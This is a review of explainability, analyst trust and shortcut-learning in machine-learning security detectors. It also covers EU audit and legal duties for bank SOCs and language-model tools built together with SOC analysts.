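Both studies predate the language-model assistants that many SOCs now use. An assistant can put its reasons in the ticket where the analyst is already working, which removes an obstacle that kept analysts from using the Sandia chart. That may be part of why analysts in the university SOC reused their assistant's output so often. But the Sandia analysts also had a more basic reason for ignoring the chart. They did not need the model's reasons to decide, and putting them in the ticket would not change that.

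### Over-reliance and aversion

Ndichu and colleagues warn that opaque alert tools can lead analysts to rely on them too much or too little. The first problem, automation bias, is the habit of deferring to a machine even when it is wrong. The second, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, sometimes even when the machine outperforms people.

Explanations are supposed to reduce both, but they can also increase over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without assessing what it said. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The critique also cites a study of brain imaging in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.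 None of this work involved security alerts. In an earlier study by the Sandia team, with participants from outside security, people often agreed with the AI whatever the explanation showed, and the number of features displayed made no significant difference.

Rastogi and colleagues unintentionally show how easily a fluent explanation can mislead. They illustrate the explanations they recommend with three log entries: a single failed password for the user "admin", a successful switch by "admin" to full administrator rights 51 seconds later, and an outgoing connection about a minute after that. Their sample explanation describes a brute-force attack, followed by an escalation of privileges and a possible theft of data, and links the sequence to a catalogued attack technique.

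The story is plausible, but the logs do not support all of it. One failed password is not a brute-force attack, and there is no entry for a successful login. The catalogued technique uses the Windows command shell, but the log entries come from a Unix-type system. A Tier 1 analyst with a full queue might not notice these errors, and an analyst who repeated the account in a report would pass them on. A plain list of the three entries would have been harder to read but would not have contained the errors.

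Some practitioners foresaw this. An engineer told Mink and colleagues that a wrong explanation might convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. An analyst in the same study suggested that tools warn users that the machine can be wrong and show them the inconsistencies in its evidence. Users could then check those inconsistencies, whereas a smooth narrative gives them nothing to check.

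The best evidence on aversion in security comes from an experiment with 57 master's students. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave each student eight reports about software flaws, adapted from those of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, and asked them to judge how likely attackers were to exploit each flaw. Every report ended with a recommendation of "medium" or "high". Half of the recommendations supposedly came from a human analyst with more than 15 years' experience, and half from an established machine learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. The researchers had reversed half of the recommendations so that they contradicted the centre's rating.

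Students disagreed with the AI's recommendations more often than with the human's. The odds of disagreement were about 1.9 times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.8. At that ratio, a student who rejected 30 per cent of the human's recommendations would reject about 45 per cent of the AI's.

Whether the recommendation was wrong had a smaller and less certain effect. Reversing a recommendation multiplied the odds of disagreement by an estimated 1.4, but the interval runs from just under 1 to about 2.1, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a doubling. Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing, with no sign that this depended on whether the recommendation was right, so they were not detectably better at spotting errors.

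The students rated advice as biased when they disagreed with it, whether it came from the AI or the human, and they did not consider the AI more biased. Their ratings are therefore poor evidence of whether the advice was biased, and the same may be true when a practitioner calls a tool biased just after overruling it.

The experiment changed only the name attached to the advice and did not test explanations. It is uncertain how far the results apply to working analysts, because the participants were students in a classroom and their answers had no consequences. Advice counted as wrong if it differed from the centre's rating, but a careful reader of a shortened report could reasonably disagree with that rating.

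### Calibrated trust or only more trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a tool when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have to count how often people follow the tool's advice when it is correct and when it is wrong. Overall accuracy scores and trust questionnaires can't replace these counts.

Suppose an AI labels each of 100 alerts "attack" or "harmless" and gets 80 right. An analyst who rejects one of the 20 wrong labels reaches the right answer.

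| | Follows correct verdicts | Follows wrong verdicts | Right decisions | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62 | 6 of 20 |
| Explanation that only raises trust | 90% | 90% | 74 | 2 of 20 |
| Explanation that calibrates trust | 90% | 30% | 86 | 14 of 20 |

In the second row, the explanation only makes the analyst more inclined to agree with the AI. Accuracy rises from 62 to 74 per cent because the AI is usually right, but the analyst now catches two of its errors instead of six. If those errors are attacks that the AI called harmless, the analyst misses four more attacks, yet the explanation would look like a success in an experiment that reported only accuracy.

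This could explain some of the results from the dashboard experiment. Rajhans calls the trust score a measure of "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the tool. The score rose along with accuracy, which could happen because participants' trust became better calibrated or because they agreed more often with a system that was mostly right. The share of participants who changed their first decision does not show which explanation is correct, because it includes both changes that corrected mistakes and changes that introduced them. Rajhans also reports that less experienced participants sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically.

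Participants in the simulation by Rastogi and colleagues matched their trust to the model's confidence 82 per cent of the time with CORTEX and 64 per cent with basic explanations. This measure has a similar problem, because an analyst who trusts a model in proportion to its confidence will be wrong when the model is confident and wrong.

To show that explanations calibrate trust, a study needs a comparison condition without explanations and cases where the AI is wrong. The table shows how well the security studies meet these requirements.

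| Study | Comparison without explanations | Cases where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rajhans | No | Not reported |
| Singh and colleagues | No, explanations in every condition | Yes |
| Phishing trial | Yes, but verdicts and reasons appeared together | None |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | No, an older display came before | Unknown |
| van Gerwen and colleagues | No explanations at all | Yes, half the recommendations |
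| Rastogi and colleagues (simulation) | No, basic explanations only | Not reported |

None of them meets both. The user study of ContextBuddy comes closest, because its results show how participants did on the alerts that the classifier got wrong. When a harmless event looked like an attack, every participant who was given explanations with all the features attached wrongly judged it to be an attack. The explanations may have caused the error, but novices might have made it without them too.

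*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes ways to match the trust signals on an alert to the decision the analyst has to make, but tests them only in simulation. It leaves a planned experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethical approval.

Some designs are meant to make people think before they agree with the AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends steps that force the user to check, such as asking why the AI's recommendation might be wrong. Rajhans suggests pointing out blind spots, for instance that the training data did not include the type of device in question. This is promising because it gives the analyst a specific reason for doubt, not just a general reminder to be sceptical.

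However, in Rajhans's experiment, the counterfactual explanations, which invited people to test the AI's reasoning, took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than the written ones and produced the highest workload. At 1,000 alerts a day, that adds 75 minutes of work. A SOC could reserve such checks for the alerts where a mistake would do the most harm, but analysts would then have little protection against over-relying on the AI for routine alerts, which can include a missed attack.

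Better explanations also cannot help analysts with alerts they never see. The product in the phishing trial normally closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone.

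## Using explanations to find bias in the training data

An opaque model makes biased training data hard to notice. A detector that recognises the attacker's behaviour and one that relies on a spurious correlation can both do well in testing. A developer who can see which features drive their scores can tell the two apart.

Developers are also better placed than analysts to use explanations. They can study hundreds of them over several days, while a Tier 1 analyst has minutes for each alert. The procedure has six steps:

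1. Explain a large number of decisions, including correct ones, because a shortcut gives the right answer on the original data.
2. List the features that dominate the explanations, separately for each type of attack.
3. Ask a security expert whether each of these features could indicate an attack.
4. Remove the doubtful features, or replace their values with random ones so that they no longer match the labels.
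5. Retrain the model and explain its decisions again, since it may have switched to another shortcut.
6. Test it on data from another source.

Separate lists are worth the effort because shortcuts vary. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a study of network traffic classifiers, found that how much the models rely on shortcuts depends heavily on which application produced the traffic.

The third step is the hardest. For example, if a detector relies on log fields that a company records only after an incident, someone has to know the logging policy to see that those fields are worthless as evidence.

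### A decision tree that imitates the model

Explanations of single alerts show a developer one decision at a time. In 2022, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a program that summarises a whole model as one small decision tree. It needs only a dataset and a way to query the model, so it works on any kind of model:

1. Trustee runs the model on the training data and records its outputs. The tree learns to reproduce these outputs, whether or not they are correct.
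2. It draws a random sample of the data, trains a tree on part of the sample, and finds the remaining examples on which the tree and the model disagree.
3. It adds those examples to the data again, with the model's outputs as labels, so that later trees pay them more attention.
4. After 50 rounds it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, which is the tree's F1 when the model's outputs count as the right answers.
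5. It prunes this tree to the ten branches that classify the most examples.
6. It repeats the whole process ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

These numbers are suggested starting points. Pruning matters because an unpruned tree can be nearly as hard to read as the model. One such tree had 899 nodes.

One model examined was a neural network that separates VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9 per cent. Trustee produced a decision tree with three tests, each on a single byte, that matched every decision the network made on the test data.

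Byte 49 was the most important. Recordings of ordinary traffic in the dataset began with an Ethernet header, but about 90 per cent of the VPN recordings did not. As a result, byte 49 held the network protocol number in VPN sessions and part of a network card's address in ordinary sessions, and the model had learned to recognise this difference between file formats.

Jacobs and colleagues then altered parts of the test data without retraining the network.

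| Bytes altered | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes in the tree made no difference, because the network could use other information in the headers instead. A tree can therefore match all of a model's outputs without showing everything the model uses. If the researchers had stopped after the second row, they might have concluded that the tree was wrong and the network was sound.

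Another model, an intrusion detector trained on CICIDS2017, had 4,480 features, each one bit of a packet header, and an F1 of 0.999. The top of its tree tested bits of the time-to-live value (TTL), a counter that the sending computer sets and each router lowers by one. In this dataset, the TTL indicated which machine had sent a packet. Most attacks came from a Linux machine that starts the counter at 64, and the flooding attacks came from a Windows machine that starts it at 128. Benign traffic came from inside the network and had crossed fewer routers.

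Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the TTL and other leading features and retrained the model, until only the optional fields of the TCP header remained. The F1 score was still 0.990. They consider a score that stays high after such removals a strong sign of spurious correlations, although genuine evidence can also be redundant.

To test the original model on another source, the researchers recorded about 12 hours of traffic on a university campus and ran the model on roughly 4,000 flows from it. Average F1 was 0.282, and the model recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. A rule-based detector supplied the labels, so some may be wrong, but label errors are very unlikely to explain why the model missed every attack of this type. The researchers did not repair either of the models they diagnosed. The second model needed different data, since removing features probably would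 not have helped when nearly every field in the training recording separated attacks from benign traffic.

### Brackets and commas as signs of a vulnerability

Arp and colleagues used explanations to examine VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. They trained it on 39,757 code snippets involving buffers (memory reserved for data), about a quarter of them vulnerable. Following the original method, they replaced variable names and numbers with placeholders and cut each snippet to 50 tokens (words and symbols).

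They then applied the attribution method LRP to the whole training set and counted which tokens most often ranked among the ten most important for a snippet. A placeholder that often stood for a buffer size was in the top ten for 70.8 per cent of snippets, and an opening bracket for 61.1 per cent. Closing square brackets and commas also ranked highly. These symbols are common in both safe and vulnerable code, so they are unlikely to reveal a vulnerability.

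Arp and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations were hard to interpret, but a comparison with a simpler model strengthened their case. With both models wrongly flagging 2.9 per cent of the safe snippets, a linear classifier that looked only at runs of three tokens found 96.3 per cent of the vulnerable ones, while VulDeePecker, which was 18 times larger, found 81.8 per cent. VulDeePecker was therefore probably combining telltale tokens rather than following the logic of the code.

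They also found that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets. This is weaker evidence about VulDeePecker, because placeholders replaced the sizes in its input. The placeholders are also a problem in themselves, since a snippet without the buffer's size may not contain enough information to judge whether data will overflow it. The researchers had cleaned the data and retrained the programs that identify a code's author, but they did not do this for VulDeePecker.

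### Repairs after an explanation

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, followed most of the procedure. They trained a classifier on only the ports, addresses and timestamps in the recordings released with Kitsune, and its macro-F1 was 0.984. This was suspiciously high for so few features, so they ran SHAP, which ranked the timestamp as the most important feature. The dataset joins separate recording sessions, one for each type of attack, and the model had learned which session a flow came from.

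Without the timestamp, macro-F1 fell to 0.662. Vela and Pellicer then added a simple automated check that fails if anyone puts a timestamp back into the training features. They measured the lower score on a held-out fifth of the same recordings, so it shows that the shortcut is gone but is little evidence of how well the repaired model would work on another network.

Later they ran a version of their system on traffic from their own computer, and it classified all 111 events as attacks. SHAP pointed to a feature that counted events from the same source within 60 seconds but did not adjust for the length of the recording, which was only 16 seconds. They added a feature for events per second. They also credit the SHAP analysis with revealing a missing attack category and training code that had ignored attack types. Feature shares alone are unlikely to have revealed either problem, though an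 odd explanation may have prompted the search.

After the corrections, the system classified about 87 per cent of the events as normal. It is unclear how many of the rest were errors, because the paper describes the traffic as legitimate but also reports that the system correctly identified a scanning machine in it. Vela and Pellicer made the corrections all at once and retested the system on the recording that had exposed the faults, though a new recording would have been a fairer test.

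Developers can sometimes convert a doubtful feature into broad categories instead of deleting it. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, suggests this, for example by replacing an address with "local" or "global". Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, show how this can fail. They replaced port numbers with four categories, including one for traffic with no port, and trained four small models on traffic from industrial devices. The models' F1 scores were about 0.97 on the original network but between 0.09 and 0.28 on two others with realistic proportions of attacks.

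SHAP showed that the port categories accounted for most of the decisions. The decision tree's most important feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5 per cent of attack traffic in the training data but only 0.42 and 0.09 per cent on the other networks. Grouping the ports into categories had preserved the shortcut in a coarser form. One of the other networks also lacked data on TCP flags, which accounts for part of the fall in performance there.

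### How much to remove

Removing one doubtful feature at a time can give misleading results. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) looked for shortcuts without computing explanations of individual decisions. They trained a one-question decision tree on each feature alone and investigated any feature whose tree scored above 0.90. They then removed three groups of suspect features in stages, each time retraining a tree-based model on an Australian dataset and testing it on a Canadian one.

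| Features removed | F1, same dataset | F1, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| TTL, packet lengths, and some TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 |

A team that stopped after the second stage would have concluded that removing features made things worse. The score on the original dataset did not show what was happening, so only step six could have guided the choice. Atif and Ali suggest that packet lengths provide both a shortcut and some genuine evidence, but they have not tested this.

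The F1 score of 0.812 was only modestly better than the 0.667 that a program would have scored by flagging everything, since half the test flows were attacks. The model also wrongly flagged 27 per cent of benign flows. The 0.812 is a biased estimate, because the researchers chose the final feature set for its good results on the Canadian data. When they trained on the Canadian data with the same features and tested on the Australian data, F1 was 0.073. A team that uses outside data to decide which features to remove needs a third source for the final test.

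Removing a suspect field can also discard real evidence, as when Roy and Minu lost all DNS beaconing detections. For this reason, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias in the Shadows* against deleting every suspect field. They propose gentler treatments, such as replacing a field's absolute value with a relative one.

### What the procedure can miss

The expert has to recognise a false cue, a step Jacobs and colleagues have not automated. This meant working out what byte 49 contained in two kinds of recording for the VPN network, and reading how the laboratory had been set up for the TTL. A company that buys a detector could query it with Trustee, but it would seldom know enough about the vendor's training data to interpret the tree, and it could not retrain the model.

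An unfaithful explanation can hide a shortcut altogether, and even an accurate one can make a shortcut look unimportant by dividing its contribution among related features. The data that Roy and Minu used has six timestamp columns. Suppose the timestamps together add 0.60 to a score, and SHAP gives each column 0.10. A genuine feature with a share of 0.15 would rank above all six, and an expert who reads only the top of the list might never see a timestamp. Adding up the shares of related features before ranking avoids this.

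Wang and colleagues avoid depending on a model or an explanation method. Their tool, BiasSeeker, measures how strongly each packet field is associated with the labels, using adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

Here I is the mutual information between field X and labels Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. E[I] is the mutual information expected by chance, and H is the uncertainty in X or Y alone. A score near 0 means no association beyond chance, and 1 means that each determines the other. An expert then reviews the highest-scoring fields. This method finds shortcuts that any model could use, whereas an explanation shows those that a particular model did use. Because the method examines one field at a time, it can miss two fields that identify an attack only in combination.

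A spurious feature can also look plausible, especially to someone who already believes the model works. One protection is to decide which features should be irrelevant before seeing any explanations. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) did this in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* for two neural networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. They listed parts of a file that should not matter, including the padding that a compiler leaves between sections, and used Integrated Gradients to measure each part's share of the attribution. On benign files, padding received 26 per cent of the attribution in one network and 41 per cent in the other. Attackers can write into this padding, so a detector that relies on it may be easy to fool. The researchers tested only 420 files and did not try to repair the networks.

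A feature can seem plausible and still mislead. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CICIDS2017 that detected every test example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers trick a server into sending back private data from its memory. The decision tree extracted from the forest split first on the size of the largest packet the server returned. An expert would probably approve of this feature, because the attack produces oversized replies.

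When the researchers removed that feature, the time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The attacker in the recording had never closed the connection between requests, so the researchers staged 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, closing the connection after each theft. The replies were about as large as before, so the tree's first rule should still have caught them, but the forest missed all 1,000. Explanations of decisions on the original data could not have shown how the forest would treat these attacks, because every Heartbleed example in that data came from a connection left open.

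## Audit rules and deployment practices

A bank's security team may refuse to act on a detector's output even if the detector is accurate and free of known shortcuts. Suppose a model gives a sign-in by the bank's treasurer a score of 95 per cent. The team locks the account, which delays a payment, and a month later an auditor asks why. The score alone does not show whether the lock was reasonable, and if nobody recorded what the analyst saw, the team has nothing else to offer. With a rule, even one that is wrong more often, the team would at least have had a readable reason to give the auditor.

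A bank security officer told Karaosman and colleagues that auditors would not accept unexplained conclusions, and a team leader said staff have to justify the output of AI tools in internal compliance reviews before they can base an incident response on it. Another complaint was that nobody tells the team when a tool was last retrained. This is a separate problem, because explaining an alert does not show that the model behind it is still the one the bank tested. The researchers interviewed no auditors, so these remarks show only what security staff expect auditors to say.

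### What the law requires in December 2026

Three EU laws bear on the question, and none of them obliges a bank to explain every alert its detector raises.

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person consents or a law authorises the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, derives a right to an explanation from the two articles together.

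The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that right in February 2025, in the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

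Most of a SOC's work falls outside these articles. Blocking a network address is not a decision about a person, and when an analyst investigates a sign-in before locking the account, a person is making the decision. A system that froze customers' accounts based on a score might well fall under the articles, and having a person approve every recommendation would not necessarily change that. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision where the lender relied heavily on it.

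The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must have ways to detect unusual activity promptly, test them regularly, record security incidents and have internal auditors review how they manage computer risks. These duties do not include explaining a model's individual outputs, so an unexplained alert is probably not a legal problem. However, Article 9 requires firms to record, test and approve changes to their systems, including software. Retraining changes how a detector behaves, so this duty probably covers it. A bank that does not know when its detector was last retrained may therefore already have a legal problem.

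The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, examine it for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make the output interpretable to users. These duties would address both of the practitioners' main complaints, but they mostly do not apply to SOC detectors.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, such as those on lifts and medical devices. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a fire alarm controller in a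 cloud computing centre.

According to *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, ai-act-law.eu's copy of one paragraph of the EU AI Act's preamble, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A detector that only protects a computing centre from intruders would therefore not count as one. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission follows this in its draft guidelines. The preamble guides interpretation but is not itself a rule, and the Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

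The position is less clear for products. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the draft guidelines from May 2026 list cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope on the Annex I route. But in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. The provider must now intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A bank's login detector is hard to fit into that definition, but software that guards the controls of a medical device might qualify.

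The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, so as of December 2026 they do not apply to any SOC.

An insider-risk tool that monitors employees could be high-risk under the EU AI Act, even if a security team runs it. The Act's preamble excludes cybersecurity tools only from the category of safety components, and Annex III separately lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. If a company dismissed someone based on the tool's output, Article 86 could entitle that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The article excludes critical infrastructure systems, and AlgoSoc argues that it matters only where the GDPR gives the person no right to an explanation.

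Two changes from July 2026 already affect security teams. Organisations that use AI must take measures to help their staff, including analysts who work with a detector, understand it. Organisations may also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A company could use such data to check whether its insider-risk tool flags some groups of employees more often than others.

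### What an auditor needs

The legal rights to an explanation belong to the person affected by a decision. An auditor wants to know whether the bank's controls work and whether staff followed them, and DORA does not specify what evidence would show that. The security officer described a real expectation, but a team can often meet it without explaining the model.

In the Frankfurt intrusion, the anonymising address, the password-spray alert and the new mailbox rule justify locking the account regardless of the model's score. The model only determined which sign-in the analyst looked at first. If the tool had locked the account by itself, the team would have had to defend the score as the reason for the lock.

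### Three safeguards

Karaosman and colleagues propose three safeguards but did not test them. They based the safeguards on their interviews and survey, and on a review of 12 papers, only one of which reported a pilot or a working deployment.

| Safeguard | What the team does | Barrier it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst review with an evidence trail | Attaches evidence and a calibrated confidence score to each output, sends low-confidence outputs to a person, and gives staff an approved, logged way to use AI | Alerts nobody can explain, and unapproved use of public chatbots |
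| Checks before release and monitoring after it | Tests the model on data representative of the organisation and against tampering, has a named person approve it, watches for drift, and keeps a way back to the old version | Mismatched data, unrecorded retraining, attacks on the model |
| Vendor AI features off until needed | Switches on a feature only for a stated purpose, with access limits and logging, and allows no automatic blocking without approval | Features that arrive with a licence and that nobody has integrated |

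Sending low-confidence outputs to a person helps only if the model's wrong outputs have low confidence scores. This was not true of some of the malware detectors that Herzog and colleagues tested. Review also fails if analysts approve whatever the tool recommends.

Testing on local data is the most direct way to address data bias, but it requires labelled examples that most teams lack. It also requires people who understand both security and machine learning, and a bank officer told the researchers they are very hard to find. None of the three safeguards would connect the scattered legacy systems that the interviewees blamed for poor data.

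Switching off vendor features reduces the number of models the team has to defend to an auditor and the number an attacker can reach. It does not make any model more accurate or easier to explain, and a useful feature may stay off because nobody has time to document its purpose.

### One arrangement for sign-ins

Practitioners already prefer to use rules and models together, and the safeguards fit into that arrangement. For example, a hypothetical company might have 100,000 sign-in attempts a day.

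1. Rules block 2,000 attempts, because they come from addresses the team has linked to earlier attacks or follow too many failed passwords.
2. A model scores the other 98,000, which include ten intrusions. Its developers have corrected the scores for how rare attacks are, so about seven in ten sign-ins that score 70 per cent are intrusions.
3. Five sign-ins score above 70 per cent, and four of them are intrusions. The system asks these users for a second proof of identity and puts the cases at the top of the queue, but only an analyst can lock an account.
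4. Another 45 score between 5 and 70 per cent, and four of them are intrusions. The model is unsure, so the system takes no action until an analyst has decided.
5. The remaining 97,950 go through, including two intrusions.
6. The system logs every block, score and decision.

The analysts review 50 cases a day and find eight of the ten intrusions. No rule should block the Frankfurt sign-in outright, because honest employees use anonymising services too. If the model gave the sign-in 40 per cent, an analyst would review it, find the password-spray alert and record that alert as the reason for locking the account.

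Random checks are a poor way to find the two intrusions that went through. An analyst who examined 20 of the 97,950 sign-ins each day would find an intrusion about once every seven years. Better tests are staging attacks and tracing each confirmed incident back to its first sign-in to look up the score the model gave it.

The arrangement can also bias the training data for the next version of the model. If the team trains only on sign-ins that passed the rules, the data will not include the attacks the rules stop, and the model will probably miss those attacks if someone later retires a rule. The log should also mark the sign-ins that nobody reviewed, so that the two missed intrusions are not labeled benign in the training data.

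### What to record

Karaosman and colleagues recommend keeping model versions, retraining triggers, evaluation summaries and decision logs. Their list omits the training data, which an auditor would need to know about to judge whether a model suits the bank's systems. The AI Act's Annex IV is a useful template for documenting that data, even for tools the Act does not cover. It calls for providers of high-risk systems to document where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it.

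| Record | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Log sources, and systems left out; dates; numbers of benign and malicious examples; who or what assigned the labels; records removed, and why | Did the data match the bank's systems? |
| Model version | Identifier; date of and reason for retraining; features; alert thresholds; correction for the base rate; the previous version | Which model was running, and what had changed? |
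| Tests | Results on the bank's own recent events, in time order and by type of attack; who approved the release | Did anyone check it before use? |
| Decision | The event; feature values at that moment; model version; score; evidence the analyst saw; who decided what, and why | Why did the team act? |

The feature values matter because nobody can reliably recalculate them later. In the earlier Dutch gateway example, a sign-in's rarity score fell from 5.3 to 0.7 within a week. An auditor who reran the same model on that sign-in a week later would get a different answer and might conclude that the analyst had investigated it for no reason.

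These records contain employees' personal data, which the GDPR does not allow a company to keep longer than it needs. When the team has to delete old logs, it can still keep the dataset description, the counts and the test results.

A bank that buys its detector cannot fill in the first two rows by itself. It can ask for that information in the contract, along with notice of each retraining. If the service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the bank inspection and audit rights, which strengthens the bank's position. The vendor may still decline to describe its training data in detail, which makes testing on the bank's own events even more important.

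### Building tools with the analysts who use them

A tool may go unused even if it satisfies auditors. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by building language-model tools with a SOC's staff. Two doctoral students worked remotely in a multinational company's SOC for about half a year in 2025. They took on some of the analysts' tasks and demonstrated new versions of the tools every week or two. The 18 participants included analysts, the SOC director, the chief information security officer and members of neighbouring teams.

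The students built three tools and a platform that picks the right one for each request.

| Tool | Built for | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query builder | SOC analysts | Writes searches for the SIEM | Poor feedback at first, more use after changes |
| Root cause analysis | SOC analysts, who report to legal staff and managers | Turns an incident's logs into a structured report | Analysts used it on real incidents |
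| Asset discovery | Vulnerability management staff | Finds machines that have stopped reporting to the security vendor and drafts emails to their owners | Stayed partly manual |

Like many detectors, the first query builder relied on examples that did not match the organisation. Nearly all of them came from the security vendor's website, and the tool produced searches with generic or invented values. The students added a separate box for pasting in logs, and the SOC director told analysts to contribute searches from their own work. Analysts then used the tool more often, and one thought it better than the vendor's equivalent. Collecting the examples took time because it added to the analysts' workload.

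The asset discovery tool could save much work only if its model called the company's internal systems by itself, which the original proposal to the company's AI governance team had not covered. The students discussed authentication and other controls with the team but never received further approval, so staff kept using the tool by hand.

The root cause analysis tool has several features that Karaosman and colleagues recommend. Its reports rank the likely causes with evidence for each, cite the internal documents they draw on and list what is missing. Its instructions require the model to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing. The tool also records inputs, outputs and analysts' feedback in an append-only log, in which nobody is supposed to change earlier entries. The students kept this log to improve the tool, but an auditor could use a similar one.

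The models ran on the company's own infrastructure, which kept incident data in the company. They used a 16-gigabyte share of one graphics processor, which limited the platform to a small model, Mistral 7B. One participant said that analysts "cannot put alerts into ChatGPT". The finance study recommends providing an approved alternative of this kind to counter the use of unapproved chatbots.

Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the tool's output as provisional. They checked whether they could follow it, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking it took more time than the tool saved. The paper also summarises an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, that supports this caution. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while analysts working with the model could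 write clearer, more consistent ones with less effort.

Most of the evidence that the company's tools helped comes from what analysts told the people who built them. Analysts reported saving time, and one, a new recruit, began investigations with the root cause tool. Some still used the tools after the students left, one of them only when needed. Hahn and colleagues did not measure time saved or errors, and they studied only one SOC, so they cannot separate the effect of building the tools together from that of having two extra developers. None of the tools detects attacks, and analysts who accept a drafted search they can read and correct might still reject a detection score they cannot check.
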